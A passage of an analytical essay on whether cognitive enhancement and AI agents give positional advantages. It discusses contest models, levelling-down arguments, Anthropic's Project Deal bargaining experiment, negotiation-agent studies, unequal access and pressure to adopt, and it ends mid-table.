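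Brighouse and Swift argue that levelling down, which means making better-off people worse off for the sake of equality, can help the worse off when people compete for jobs. Most philosophers consider it pointless because it usually benefits nobody. But suppose Mary, who has a master's degree, keeps losing jobs to Donna, who has a doctorate. If universities stopped awarding doctorates, Mary would learn nothing new, but her chances of getting those jobs would improve. Someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off therefore has a reason to hold Donna back, even if he doesn't value equality in itself. Brighouse and Swift treat this as one consideration among several and accept that the other benefits of education may outweigh it. The argument would also apply if Donna's advantage were a better AI model.

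### A contest in numbers

Suppose two people compete for a prize worth 100, and each person's chance of winning equals that person's share of their combined ability. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If each has one unit of ability, each has an even chance and expects 50. Suppose either can triple their ability at a cost of 10. If only one does so, that person holds three of the four units and expects 75 minus the cost, or 65, while the other expects 25. If both do so, each holds three of the six units, the odds are even again, and each expects 50 minus the cost, or 40.

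| Who augments | Results from the contest alone | Results with an added benefit of 15 for each augmented person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Only one | 65 and 25 | 80 and 25 |
| Both | 40 and 40 | 55 and 55 |

Each person does better by augmenting, whatever the other does. A person who augments gets 65 instead of 50 against an unaugmented rival, and 40 instead of 25 against an augmented one. But if both augment for this reason, they get 40 each, when they would have had 50 each if neither had augmented. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

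The last column adds an absolute benefit, one that does not depend on anybody else, such as more interesting work or an earlier end to the day. The two people now do better if both augment than if neither does, as they would with any benefit larger than the cost of 10. The benefit does nothing for someone who cannot augment, who still expects only 25.

These figures depend on how closely the odds follow ability. If the more able person always won, someone who augmented alone would expect 90 and the other would expect nothing. The number of competitors matters too. Ten equal contestants each expect 10. If one of them triples her ability, her chance of winning rises to one in four, and each of the others expects about 8.3. Together the other nine lose 15, though probably none of them would notice.

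### Enhancement in education

Roache, who also co-wrote *Smart Policy*, gives two reasons against banning drugs such as modafinil from schools and universities for the sake of fair competition. First, students study partly to understand the world. If a drug helped them do that, a ban would sacrifice some of that understanding to keep their ranking fair. Second, competition would still be unequal under a ban, because some students are naturally quicker, some have private tutors, some have to work in the evenings, and many drink coffee. Schools tolerate all of this, so opponents of the drugs need to explain how taking a drug differs from hiring a tutor.

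Roache agrees that society should discourage an enhancement whose only value is to help people beat others. But she thinks this would apply to education only if education's entire value lay in competing for qualifications. Qualifications would then be purely positional, and the argument for banning the drugs would also be an argument for banning qualifications.

That last step is too quick, because qualifications help employers find people who can do a job, and they would do so even if students got nothing else from their studies. Society can therefore protect examinations for the information they provide and still let students use what they like to prepare. The comparison with tutors also works less well for AI than for drugs. A student with a good tutor or an effective stimulant should know more by the time of the examination. An AI model that writes a student's coursework raises the mark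 but may teach the student nothing, in which case most of the gain is positional.

### Benefits to other people

Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement*, accept that purely positional enhancements would draw people into an "arms race" in which every gain caused an equal loss to somebody else. In the contest, for example, one person gains 25 and the other loses 25 before costs. But Bostrom and Sandberg deny that most mental abilities are purely positional. A good memory is worth having whether or not other people have one, and someone who reasons well enough to solve a public problem helps people who were never competing with her.

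They cite an estimate that one additional IQ point raises income by 2.1% for men and 3.6% for women. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because part of the extra income may come from getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. In the contest, either person gains 25 before costs by augmenting alone, but if both augment, neither wins more often than before. Multiplying one person's extra income by the size of the population therefore doesn't give society's gain from enhancement.

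Allen Buchanan puts more weight on benefits to others than anyone else in the debate does. In *Enhancement and the Ethics of Development* (2008), he notes that much of the literature assumes enhancement carries large risks for society but mainly benefits the enhanced. In Douglas's summary of the argument, many enhancements would raise productivity, and people without them could gain from lower prices, faster scientific progress and more help with threats such as pandemics. Buchanan also points to network effects, in which each person's enhancement becomes more useful as others adopt theirs, as happened with telephones.

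Sumner's rewrite of Bun probably helped the developers who use it, by making it less prone to memory errors, and hurt the makers of rival toolkits, by giving them a faster competitor.

Augmentation could leave nobody worse off if it enlarged the prize enough. Once both people have augmented, a prize of 120 is enough to give each of them the 50 they started with. If one person is left behind with a one-in-four chance of winning, the prize has to double to 200 for that chance to be worth 50. Growth can compensate people left behind, but that takes far more growth than making the race worthwhile for those in it. The gains also have to reach the people who lost out. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, clients benefit, but a solicitor who has lost those clients may not.

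Some people who lose out have no claim to compensation. Douglas imagines a student, Jane, who cannot afford the latest textbook, which all her classmates have, but who can get cognitive-enhancing drugs that they are not using. If she takes the drugs, her classmates become less competitive, but the advantage they lose was plausibly unfair. Bostrom and Sandberg thought that such cases might be common. They suggested that it may be easier to improve people at the lower end of the range of cognitive ability, because brains at the upper end already work close to their biological limit.

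### Freiman's case against levelling down

Freiman denies that education is positional even as a way to get a job. In his example, Donna beats Mary to a research post, cures cancer there, and uses her new funding to hire Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Mary still ranks below Donna, but her master's degree has become more valuable. Freiman concedes that Mary loses a job to Donna at the time, but he compares jobs to apples. The supply of apples is also fixed at any one time, and a rich buyer can outbid a poor one, yet nobody thinks apples are positional, because farmers can grow more.

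Freiman supports the argument with an estimate that each year of schooling adds about 0.58 percentage points to economic growth. If levelling down took away a year of schooling per person and growth fell from 3% to 2.42%, a worker with a starting salary of $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over 50 years. This calculation assumes that wages grow as fast as the economy. It also assumes a much harsher policy than abolishing doctorates, since few people take doctorates. Freiman calls his comments merely suggestive.

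His point about substitutes is more convincing. Employers have to choose between applicants somehow, so if degrees no longer distinguished them, people would try to stand out through chess, music or athletics, which probably do less to create jobs. Similarly, a firm that managed to keep AI out of its application forms might reward applicants who had paid for coaching.

Freiman is probably right about jobs, given enough time. But his argument does not extend to things that cannot grow, and he accepts that political power is one of them, since doubling everyone's votes would change nothing. Lawsuits that only one side can win and negotiations over a fixed sum are similar. Accountability also depends partly on relative ability. A regulator that audits AI-assisted firms by hand becomes less able to hold them to account, even though its own staff are as competent as before, and economic growth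 would not reverse this.

### Sparrow's "enhanced rat race"

Most versions of the positional objection are about a single round of competition. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) considers enhancements that keep improving. He argues that people could end up worse off than if enhancement had never become available, because each enhancement would soon go out of date.

The argument assumes, among other things, that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best one available looks clunky within five years and is badly out of date within ten. If progress were much slower, people would keep their advantage for decades before giving way to younger people, much as they do now. Sparrow also sets aside the "Singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes almost infinitely fast, because it invites unlimited speculation.

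Another premise is that people cannot update their enhancements. Parents can edit an embryo's genes only once. Brain implants may need to be implanted in early childhood, while the brain can still learn to use them, as with cochlear implants for deaf children. Surgery on adults may leave scar tissue that prevents them from getting a newer implant later. The argument also requires that society stays competitive, and that the harm of falling behind outweighs the absolute benefits of the enhancement.

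Sparrow thinks that in such a world, people would be at their peak relative to others for only two or three years in their early twenties, instead of the 20 or 30 years they have now. They would work furiously in those years to prepare for a long decline. People born only a few years apart would have very different prospects, and the generation of a person's enhancement would divide society as class does. Many would regret that they or their parents had not waited for better enhancements, and would envy those who had them.

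The contest gives the same result. Someone who has tripled his ability from 1 to 3 has a one-in-four chance of winning against a newcomer with an ability of 9, the same chance an unaugmented person had against him. Against someone from the next generation, with an ability of 27, his chance is one in ten.

Other writers had already warned that people might compete for enhancements to gain rank. Sparrow adds that people who want only the absolute benefits would be drawn into this competition too. Parents who improve their daughter's memory because they love learning still give her a memory that will be out of date before she looks for a job. So it may be rational both to accept an enhancement once other people have it and to vote for a law that keeps it from everyone.

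Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, applied the argument to gene editing, and the replies objected to different parts of it. Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, doubted that progress would be fast enough. Thousands of genetic interactions influence traits such as intelligence, and researchers would have to wait for edited children to grow up to know whether an edit had worked. This is a good objection to the genetic version of the argument, although Sparrow never predicted rapid progress and was only asking what would follow if the enthusiasts were right about it.

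In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu rejects the prospect of better enhancements as a reason to ban current ones, even if progress is fast. Suppose gene editing could have let him live to 160, but the law forbade it because people born ten years later would live to 320. He would be furious at losing 80 good years, even though others could have had 240. The example favors his argument because a long life keeps most of its value however long other people live. His argument is weaker for an enhancement that people would buy mainly to keep their jobs.

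### How far the argument applies to AI

AI progresses even faster than Sparrow assumed, but there is little reason to expect it to create the age divide he feared, because a 60-year-old can switch to a new model on the same day as a 20-year-old.

In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher considers AI a more immediate threat than gene editing because machines may take over the work. If they did, enhanced and unenhanced people would both lose the jobs they compete for. Danaher hopes that people would then stop valuing one another mainly for what they produce.

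As long as people still compete with AI's help, the main problem is the cost of keeping up. Sparrow observes that in consumer electronics the price of a given feature falls while the price of the newest equipment stays about the same. People who spend everything on the newest equipment may therefore never be able to afford it again. Suppose that each year a new model triples ability and costs 10. Two people who both buy it every year each expect 40 a year after paying for it, and after five years each has spent 50 to stay level. If last year's model is free, someone who uses it instead saves the 10 but expects only 25.

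People who stop paying for AI altogether may fall further behind than Sparrow's outdated generations, who keep the enhancements they have. Unless a free model is good enough, AI users go back to what they can do unaided. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because a brain implant gave him direct access to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and the implant stops working, he is worse off than if he had never had it. A programmer who has only worked through AI agents would have a milder version of this problem if she lost access to them.

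This calculation leaves out the absolute benefits, which may also grow with each model. Keeping up is worthwhile if each new model makes people's work better or easier by more than it costs, even when nobody gets ahead. That is plausible for medical researchers, whose discoveries can benefit everyone, but much less so for two firms that use AI to outbid each other for the same advertising space.

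### What access, diffusion and bans can repair

Subsidised access helps people who cannot afford to augment. But if the public pays for both contestants, each expects 50, the same as if neither had augmented, and taxpayers have spent 20. Subsidies therefore make most sense for enhancements with large absolute benefits. Bostrom and Roache suggest that the benefits to society might be large enough to justify subsidies for the poor on economic grounds alone, as with schooling. Sparrow replies that a government would have to update the whole population every few years, at enormous cost. AI would be easier to subsidise than implants because nobody needs an operation, but the government would have to keep paying for it.

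Veit (2018), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, expects the market to make enhancement more widely available. If an enhancement raises people's earnings, banks should be willing to lend them the money for it, as they do for education, and some employers will pay for it. Loans would help people with no savings, but a bank considers only whether the borrower can repay. In the contest, a loan of 10 brings either borrower 25 before costs, whether or not the other has augmented. A bank would therefore lend to both, and both would end up with 40.

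Faster diffusion, the spread of a technology to more people, addresses a different loss. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane argue in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* that when only some people have a powerful innovation, they gain opportunities to dominate and exclude the rest. They propose a new international institution to reduce this problem. Even a two-year lead might let a group win lasting contracts or influence the rules, so timing matters as well as price. Money cannot always close the gap, because some tools, like the unreleased model Sumner used, are not for sale.

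Spreading the technology can also increase the waste. The two contestants' combined result is 90 if one of them augments and 80 if both do. Unless each augmented person also gets an absolute benefit of more than 10, wider use makes the outcome fairer but leaves them with less in total.

A ban within a particular contest prevents the waste. If neither person may augment, both keep their 50, and people remain free to use the technology elsewhere. Bostrom and Sandberg note that many elementary schools forbid calculators in mathematics lessons while children learn basic arithmetic, then allow them in higher grades. A general ban would also give up the absolute benefits. Veit expects it would create a black market with higher prices as well, which could leave access more unequal than a free market would.

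Even a narrow ban may only move the competition elsewhere. Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, argues that if the state capped spending on schooling, rich parents would still favour their own children, but in ways that helped poorer children less. A ban on AI would also be hard to enforce. Sparrow would restrict enhancements through the surgeons and doctors who provide them, but people can use AI without a professional. Such a ban therefore works best where someone can watch the people competing, as in an examination hall.

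Most of the work in a lawsuit takes place over months in private offices, where nobody could enforce a ban on AI. Giving the weaker side comparable AI help would probably be better, much as many countries fund lawyers for people accused of serious crimes. The two sides may then spend more than if neither had used AI, but a defendant with a good case would keep a fair chance of winning.

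## Who gains from AI assistance, and whether the losers notice

Nobody can give the weaker side comparable AI help without knowing whose help is worse. In December 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment on its own staff in which people with a weaker AI model got worse deals but rated them about as highly as other participants rated theirs. If that is common, it makes accountability harder, because people seldom demand an explanation for a loss they have not noticed.

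### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their AI agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone for approval. Afterwards people met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

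Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. People exchanged goods based only on the results of one all-Opus market, but they didn't learn which market was real, or how the markets differed, until after a survey about all four. Because the models were assigned at random, keener traders were no more likely to get the better one.

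In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, so the average person took part in about five. The table gives the estimated advantage of having Opus. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models did equally well, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
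| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are about a fifth of the median price, $12, and about an eighth of the mean, $20.05. For 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, with an Opus seller in one and a Haiku seller in the other, the Opus seller's advantage was $3.64. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

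A better price only moves money from one colleague to another. The extra deals look more like an absolute benefit, since both sides normally gain from a sale, but some may have come at other people's expense. The four markets produced 782 deals altogether, which means the other three averaged slightly more than the real one. Weaker agents do not seem to have reduced trade much, so they may have lost sales and bargains to stronger ones.

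### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to choose Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the vote is compatible with either no preference or a fairly clear one.

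Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. They may instead have noticed and not cared. They were clearing out their closets with a budget from their employer, and may have cared less about a couple of dollars than about which books they ended up with. The ratings measured fairness and satisfaction, not whether people thought a different agent would have got them a better price.

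Still, ordinary buyers and sellers would be even less likely to notice. Participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them. Outside an experiment, the owner of the bicycle sees only that it sold for $38, which may be as much as she hoped for.

The experiment has other limits. The volunteers all worked for Anthropic, and 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The price estimates cover only completed sales, which the agents had partly chosen, so Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at bargaining. Anthropic also sells both models and would profit if customers believed that the more expensive one paid for itself, though it did publish the results that were not significant. The market was also gentle. One employee asked his agent to come across as nice because the buyers would be his coworkers, so the gap could well be larger between strangers.

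### Better models and better instructions

Models from other companies also differ in how well they bargain. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against all nine, including itself. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget, which ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to agree.

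To estimate what a weaker agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues started with deals in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides. When one of three weaker models replaced it as the seller, the buyer paid 9.5% less on average, and 14.13% less with the oldest of them, GPT-3.5. The seller's profit would have fallen by a larger percentage, since the cost of the goods stayed the same. When the weaker models acted as buyers, they paid only 1 to 2% more. Property dominates these averages, since the mean price was about $1.4 million.

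The choice of model generally mattered more for sellers than for buyers. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across selling models, but with GPT-3.5 as the seller it varied by only 2.6 points across buying models. If this holds for newer models, a small trader selling through a weak agent would lose more, at least as a share of the price, than a household shopping through one.

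Some of the weaker models' mistakes would be easy to notice. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and this happened most often to buyers with tight budgets. Other agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Users can see an overdraft or compare the bill with the list price, but they would find it harder to tell that a better agent would have won a discount.

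Bargaining hard was not always profitable. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices but closed relatively few deals, and GPT-4.1 made more money overall. The study used nine models that are now old and no human users, so its percentages are a poor guide to the gaps between today's agents.

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied the person instructing it. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two agents were dividing $4,000. If they failed to agree, both sides got nothing. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus for a better result. Another group bargained over the same car in person and in real time, without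 agents.

In *Agentic Interactions*, the deals that agents negotiated for people varied, if anything, more than the deals people negotiated for themselves, even though everyone had the same goal and the same information. Participants' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, and the wording of their instructions to the agents explained 63%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to make an agent pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

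A summary of the same experiment in eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that people split the $4,000 evenly in about 35% of deals and agents in 14%. It also reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. eLLMo sells simulated customers and has a commercial interest in showing that instructions shape what AI does, so these figures deserve some caution. If the first comparison is right, delegation weakens a custom that protects poor bargainers, since people who split the difference out of politeness don't need to be good at negotiating.

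The two experiments with human participants seem to disagree. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, while in Project Deal the model mattered and the instructions had little effect. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining were no more likely to sell their items and did not pay less for what they bought. They earned about $6 more per item sold, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the first place.

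The difference may come from who wrote the instructions. Participants in the car experiment had to write a whole strategy themselves, while Anthropic's employees only had to answer questions. Anthropic also tested only how aggressive the instructions were, not their other features. If authorship explains the difference, a good interview could largely protect people who are bad at instructing agents, though not people who cannot afford a good model.

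Negotiating skill probably still helps people who delegate to an AI agent. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a competition in which agents following instructions written by people conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan (2026), agents that combine established principles of human negotiation with AI-specific techniques should far outperform agents that rely on either alone. It adds that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers. A small supplier may therefore already be bargaining against a well-designed agent, with no way of knowing what terms another supplier's agent obtained.

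### How delegation differs from using a better tool

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, offer a framework for these disparities. They divide them into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability covers whether a person can get an agent and whether they can use it. An agent may be legal and on sale where someone lives, but they may be unable to afford it, or it may work badly in their language. Quality includes the intelligence of the underlying model as well as the agent's speed, reliability, behavioural tendencies and access to other systems. An agent that can log in to a bank and dispute a charge is more useful than an equally intelligent one that can only explain how to do it. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once.

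Several modest agents may outperform one advanced agent if they work in different ways. Identical copies tend to produce overlapping work, so each additional copy contributes less. Sumner avoided this by having some copies of Claude check the others' code.

According to Sharp and colleagues, agents differ from earlier technology in two ways. First, a person can delegate work to many agents at once. Someone with a better spreadsheet still has to do the accounts, whereas someone with fifty agents is more like a manager with a staff. Second, agents compete directly with each other. A word processor can help someone write a complaint, but an agent can also argue the case with the recipient's agent.

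Neither feature is entirely new. Rich people have always had staff, and have sent lawyers to deal with people who had none. Sharp and colleagues ask whether unequal access to agents calls for a stricter standard of justice than unequal access to such experts, and leave the question open. The comparison with lawyers helps their case in one respect, because most people know when they are facing a lawyer without having one. A person with an inferior agent is represented, and may assume that the two sides are even.

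Direct competition need not be bad for everyone. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups. They had an AI that could suggest a move, criticise their own move or take over completely. Most preferred to use it as an adviser, but groups gained most when members could let it take over. People who keep control because they distrust delegation may therefore forgo some benefit for themselves and the people they trade with. In these games, a good deal could make the whole group better off, whereas the Camry negotiation only divided $4,000.

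The law is unlikely to help people who lose out. Sharp and colleagues point out that the harm can build up from many small asymmetries, without any clearly defined wrong. A Haiku user in Project Deal lost about $2.50 on each trade, but nobody had deceived her, so she would have had nothing to sue over even if she had found out. The same loss on every purchase for ten years would matter, but there would still be no apparent wrong in any single transaction.

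A regulator could find such losses by copying Anthropic's method, putting the same purchase through several agents and comparing the prices. Sharp and colleagues propose measuring a similar gap, between free and premium agents on standard tasks, and also how many people at each income level use agents. Their paper contains no measurements. Fixed prices are an older protection, sparing bad hagglers from having to haggle. Agents could undermine it if shops start to treat the price on the label as an opening offer.

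### When assistance narrows gaps

The best-known evidence from workplaces suggests the opposite. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which Sharp and colleagues cite, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI system that suggested replies during chats. On average, the workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The less skilled and less experienced improved by about 30%, while the best workers became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. This is probably because the system had learned from the best workers' conversations and passed on their methods to the others.

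Sharp and colleagues also cite *The uneven impact of generative artificial intelligence on entrepreneurial performance* (2026), by Nicholas Otis and others, which found a less encouraging pattern among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some of the owners got an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference, but owners who had been doing well improved by 15% or more, while those who had been doing badly did roughly a tenth worse than similar owners without the adviser.

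The two kinds of work differ in how much judgment they require from the user. A support worker gets a suggestion about the problem in front of her and soon learns whether it worked. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask, which of several plausible suggestions suits his shop, and whether he can afford to try it. If he chooses badly, he may not find out for months. Ma and colleagues' experiment, in which participants who knew more about data science understood the work they had done with an agent better than novices did, fits this explanation.

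Whether AI assistance narrows or widens the gap between people depends on the kind of help it gives. Suppose one person completes 4 tasks a day and another completes 10. An assistant that brings anyone below 9 up to 9 shrinks the gap from 6 tasks to 1. Agents that triple each person's output raise them to 12 and 30, so the first person still gains a lot, but the gap grows to 18. If the second person can also pay for more agents, it grows further.

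AI assistance tends to narrow gaps between people when it supplies knowledge that weaker workers lack, everyone has the same system, and mistakes show up quickly. It tends to widen them when people have to set the goals and judge the results, or when some can buy more agents than others. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the narrowing seen among support workers will last as companies move from tools that assist people to agents that run whole processes. The studies that found this narrowing tested assistive tools, and agents leave less for a novice to do.

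The workplace evidence also covers only people who already have a job. Sharp and colleagues cite research on industries exposed to AI in which hiring for junior roles has fallen while senior employment has held steady or grown. An employer that could use AI to make a novice nearly as good as an expert may decide not to hire the novice. AI can therefore narrow the gap between colleagues while making it harder for others to get hired.

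### Who can use what in late 2026

Basic agents are now cheap. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called Dots, at the end of September, alongside a $500-a-month subscription (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). By December 2 they were available on the $20 plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). These agents can complete tasks on a user's computer on their own initiative, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release as part of a contest with Meta's rival assistant. That release came about nine weeks after the introduction, a much shorter gap than the two-year lead that might let a group lock in its advantages.

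A $500 monthly plan costs 25 times as much as a $20 one, and even the cheaper plan's $240 a year is a lot of money in much of the world. But price is only part of the gap. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic systems alongside lasting inequality in the most valuable uses. They add that a cheaper tier may be good enough where extra capability brings little extra benefit. That is plausible for booking a train or filling in a form, but in a negotiation, how good an agent needs to be depends on the other side's agent.

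Websites can also limit what a subscription is worth by blocking agents, so even an excellent agent may not work on the sites where a subscriber needs it. Pattison and colleagues report that the head of product at the social network X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access through agents.

Access to the most powerful models depends on permission. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and biology research that only vetted organisations can use. Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards in those two fields. When Anthropic released the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it charged the same for both, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries belonged to the partner programme in June, and an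 ordinary customer could not have joined by paying more.

This restriction has a good reason, since a model that finds security flaws is as useful to a thief as to a bank. Opening it to everyone would equalise access but probably make many people less safe. However, the company that sells the model also decides who qualifies, and its own staff may benefit first. eWeek reports that Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up parts of protein design about tenfold. Anthropic has since widened access somewhat by letting security teams apply to use advanced cyber capabilities on several of its other models.

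For everyday uses, Sharp and colleagues suggest exploring "universal basic agency", which would guarantee every citizen access to a capable agent. It would treat that access as what John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones, and people could still buy a better agent.

Such a guarantee would help most with forms, benefits and official letters, where a competent agent gets people what they are entitled to even if someone else has a better one. It would help less in a market. Everyone in Project Deal had a free working agent, which is roughly what universal basic agency would provide, and the Haiku users still got worse prices. To protect people in negotiations, a government would have to keep improving the public agent as private ones improved, or limit what the stronger side could use.

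## How people come under pressure to adopt

A guaranteed public agent would help people who want an agent and cannot afford one. It could also make life harder for people who do not want one, because offices would have less reason to keep answering the telephone once everyone had an agent. Greely and colleagues (2008) described the same problem with drugs in *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*. Giving every exam candidate free access to an enhancer would make the exam fairer, but it could also put pressure on candidates who did not want to take anything.

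Pressure to adopt cognitive augmentation can come from someone with the power to give orders, or from competition, when other people's adoption puts those who refuse at a disadvantage. Sometimes an institution also starts to treat what augmented people can do as normal, so that even someone with no wish to compete falls short. People who are ordered to adopt know whom to complain about, but those who fall behind their colleagues may find that nobody has wronged them.

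### Orders

Farah, Illes and colleagues (2004), in *Neurocognitive Enhancement*, expected employers to see the advantages of a more attentive workforce, and teachers those of more receptive pupils. They asked what would happen if keeping a job or a school place came to depend on taking a drug. A federal court had already settled part of this question in 1991, when it ruled in *Valerie v. Derry Cooperative School District* that a New Hampshire school district could not make a child's education conditional on taking Ritalin against the parents' wishes. Connecticut later restricted what school staff may say to parents about psychiatric drugs.

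Such rules are useful because the people who give advice about enhancement often gain from its use. Greely and colleagues point out that widespread use would benefit schools by making classrooms more orderly and raising test scores, and employers by raising productivity. They would forbid compulsory enhancement except in particular occupations where it made people substantially safer, for example if an extremely safe drug helped surgeons perform risky operations. They would reconsider this ban if an enhancement proved safe and effective enough.

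Forlini and Hall (2016), in *The is and ought of the Ethics of Neuroenhancement*, think most people would object to an employer that made its staff take enhancers, even if the drugs were safe. If they are right, the objection is partly about who controls a worker's body and mind, so safer drugs would not remove it. In 2008 the bioethicist Jacob Appel proposed a law that would leave people free to enhance themselves but forbid employers and insurers to discriminate against those who did not. He modelled it on a proposed American law against genetic discrimination.

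Soldiers have the least freedom to refuse. The United States and other countries have long offered them amphetamines and modafinil to keep them alert. According to Greely and colleagues, the law requires American soldiers to take medication if a superior orders it for the sake of their military performance. *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* notes that the US Air Force has approved modafinil for its pilots.

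When the military approves a drug, its approval can come close to an order to take it. The U.S. Air Force's consent form for Dexedrine, a brand of amphetamine, became public after an American pilot mistakenly bombed and killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan in 2002. The form stated that taking the drug was voluntary, but it also warned that a commander might find a pilot who declined it unfit to fly a particular mission.

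Civilian employers can also impose technology that affects or reads the brain. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* (Inglese and Lavazza, 2021) cites reports, mainly from China, of workers and students required to wear helmets that read their brain activity. The helmets monitor people rather than enhance them, but an employer who can require them could probably require enhancers too.

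Voluntary use can also lead to government mandates. Douglas imagines a government that sees how much more productive enhanced workers are and makes enhancement compulsory for everyone. He notes that governments made primary schooling compulsory partly because they believed it would raise productivity.

### Competition without orders

Farah and colleagues found competition harder to deal with than explicit orders. People who work beside enhanced coworkers have an incentive to enhance themselves too, and the researchers could not easily name a law that protects anyone from it. The two people competing for a prize of 100 faced the same kind of incentive.

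Competition between firms and orders from managers often combine. *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors* describes a hypothetical transport company that gets its drivers to take drugs for wakefulness. Its lorries travel further with fewer stops, and its rivals must do the same or risk going out of business. A manager at a rival firm, under pressure himself, then orders a driver to take the drugs. A right to refuse would help that driver keep his job only if it applied to every firm, because otherwise the firm that respected it might close. Limits on driving hours apply to every firm in this way.

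Surveys of students give some idea of how strong the pressure to take enhancement drugs has been. Farah and colleagues reported in 2004 that as many as 16% of students on some American campuses might be using prescription stimulants to study. In 2008, Greely and colleagues cited an estimate of almost 7% across US universities, and up to 25% in the past year on some campuses. The high figures come from particular campuses. Forlini and Hall concluded in 2016 that use was modest even in universities, where commentators had expected most of it. Most students therefore seem to have resisted any pressure to take the drugs.

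Some people felt that they had "no choice" but to use stimulants, even though they believed the decision should be personal. Forlini and Hall report that people were more willing to take the drugs if they thought their peers were doing so, because they did not want to be at a disadvantage. Other studies found weaker effects of peer pressure, and one found the opposite. *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement* (Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 40 studies of opinion and found that coercion was among the public's three most common concerns, along with medical safety and fairness.

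In these surveys, people responded to their beliefs about their peers, which can be wrong. Stimulants have small effects in healthy people and few students take them, but a student who believes half her class has found an effective drug will feel as much pressure as if it were true. Publishing accurate figures on use and effects might relieve some of the pressure at little cost. This would help less with AI, because many more people use it and the gains are often real.

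### A rising standard

When institutions change what they expect of people, they can leave some behind, even those who are not seeking an advantage. Buchanan (1996) developed this idea in *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* while writing about genetics. He distinguishes a defect, which is a fact about a person, from a disability, which also depends on what society requires people to do. A man who could not read had little trouble in a medieval village but would be disabled in a modern city.

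Buchanan uses the term "dominant cooperative scheme" for the main institutions through which people work, learn and govern themselves. If a society organised this scheme around higher abilities, people whose abilities had not changed would become disabled relative to it.

Suppose an unaugmented worker produces 100 units a month, an augmented worker produces 150, and their employer expects everyone to reach the average. If a share *p* of the workers augment, that average is 100 + 50*p* units.

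| Share augmented | Expected standard | Shortfall of an unaugmented worker | Margin of an augmented worker |
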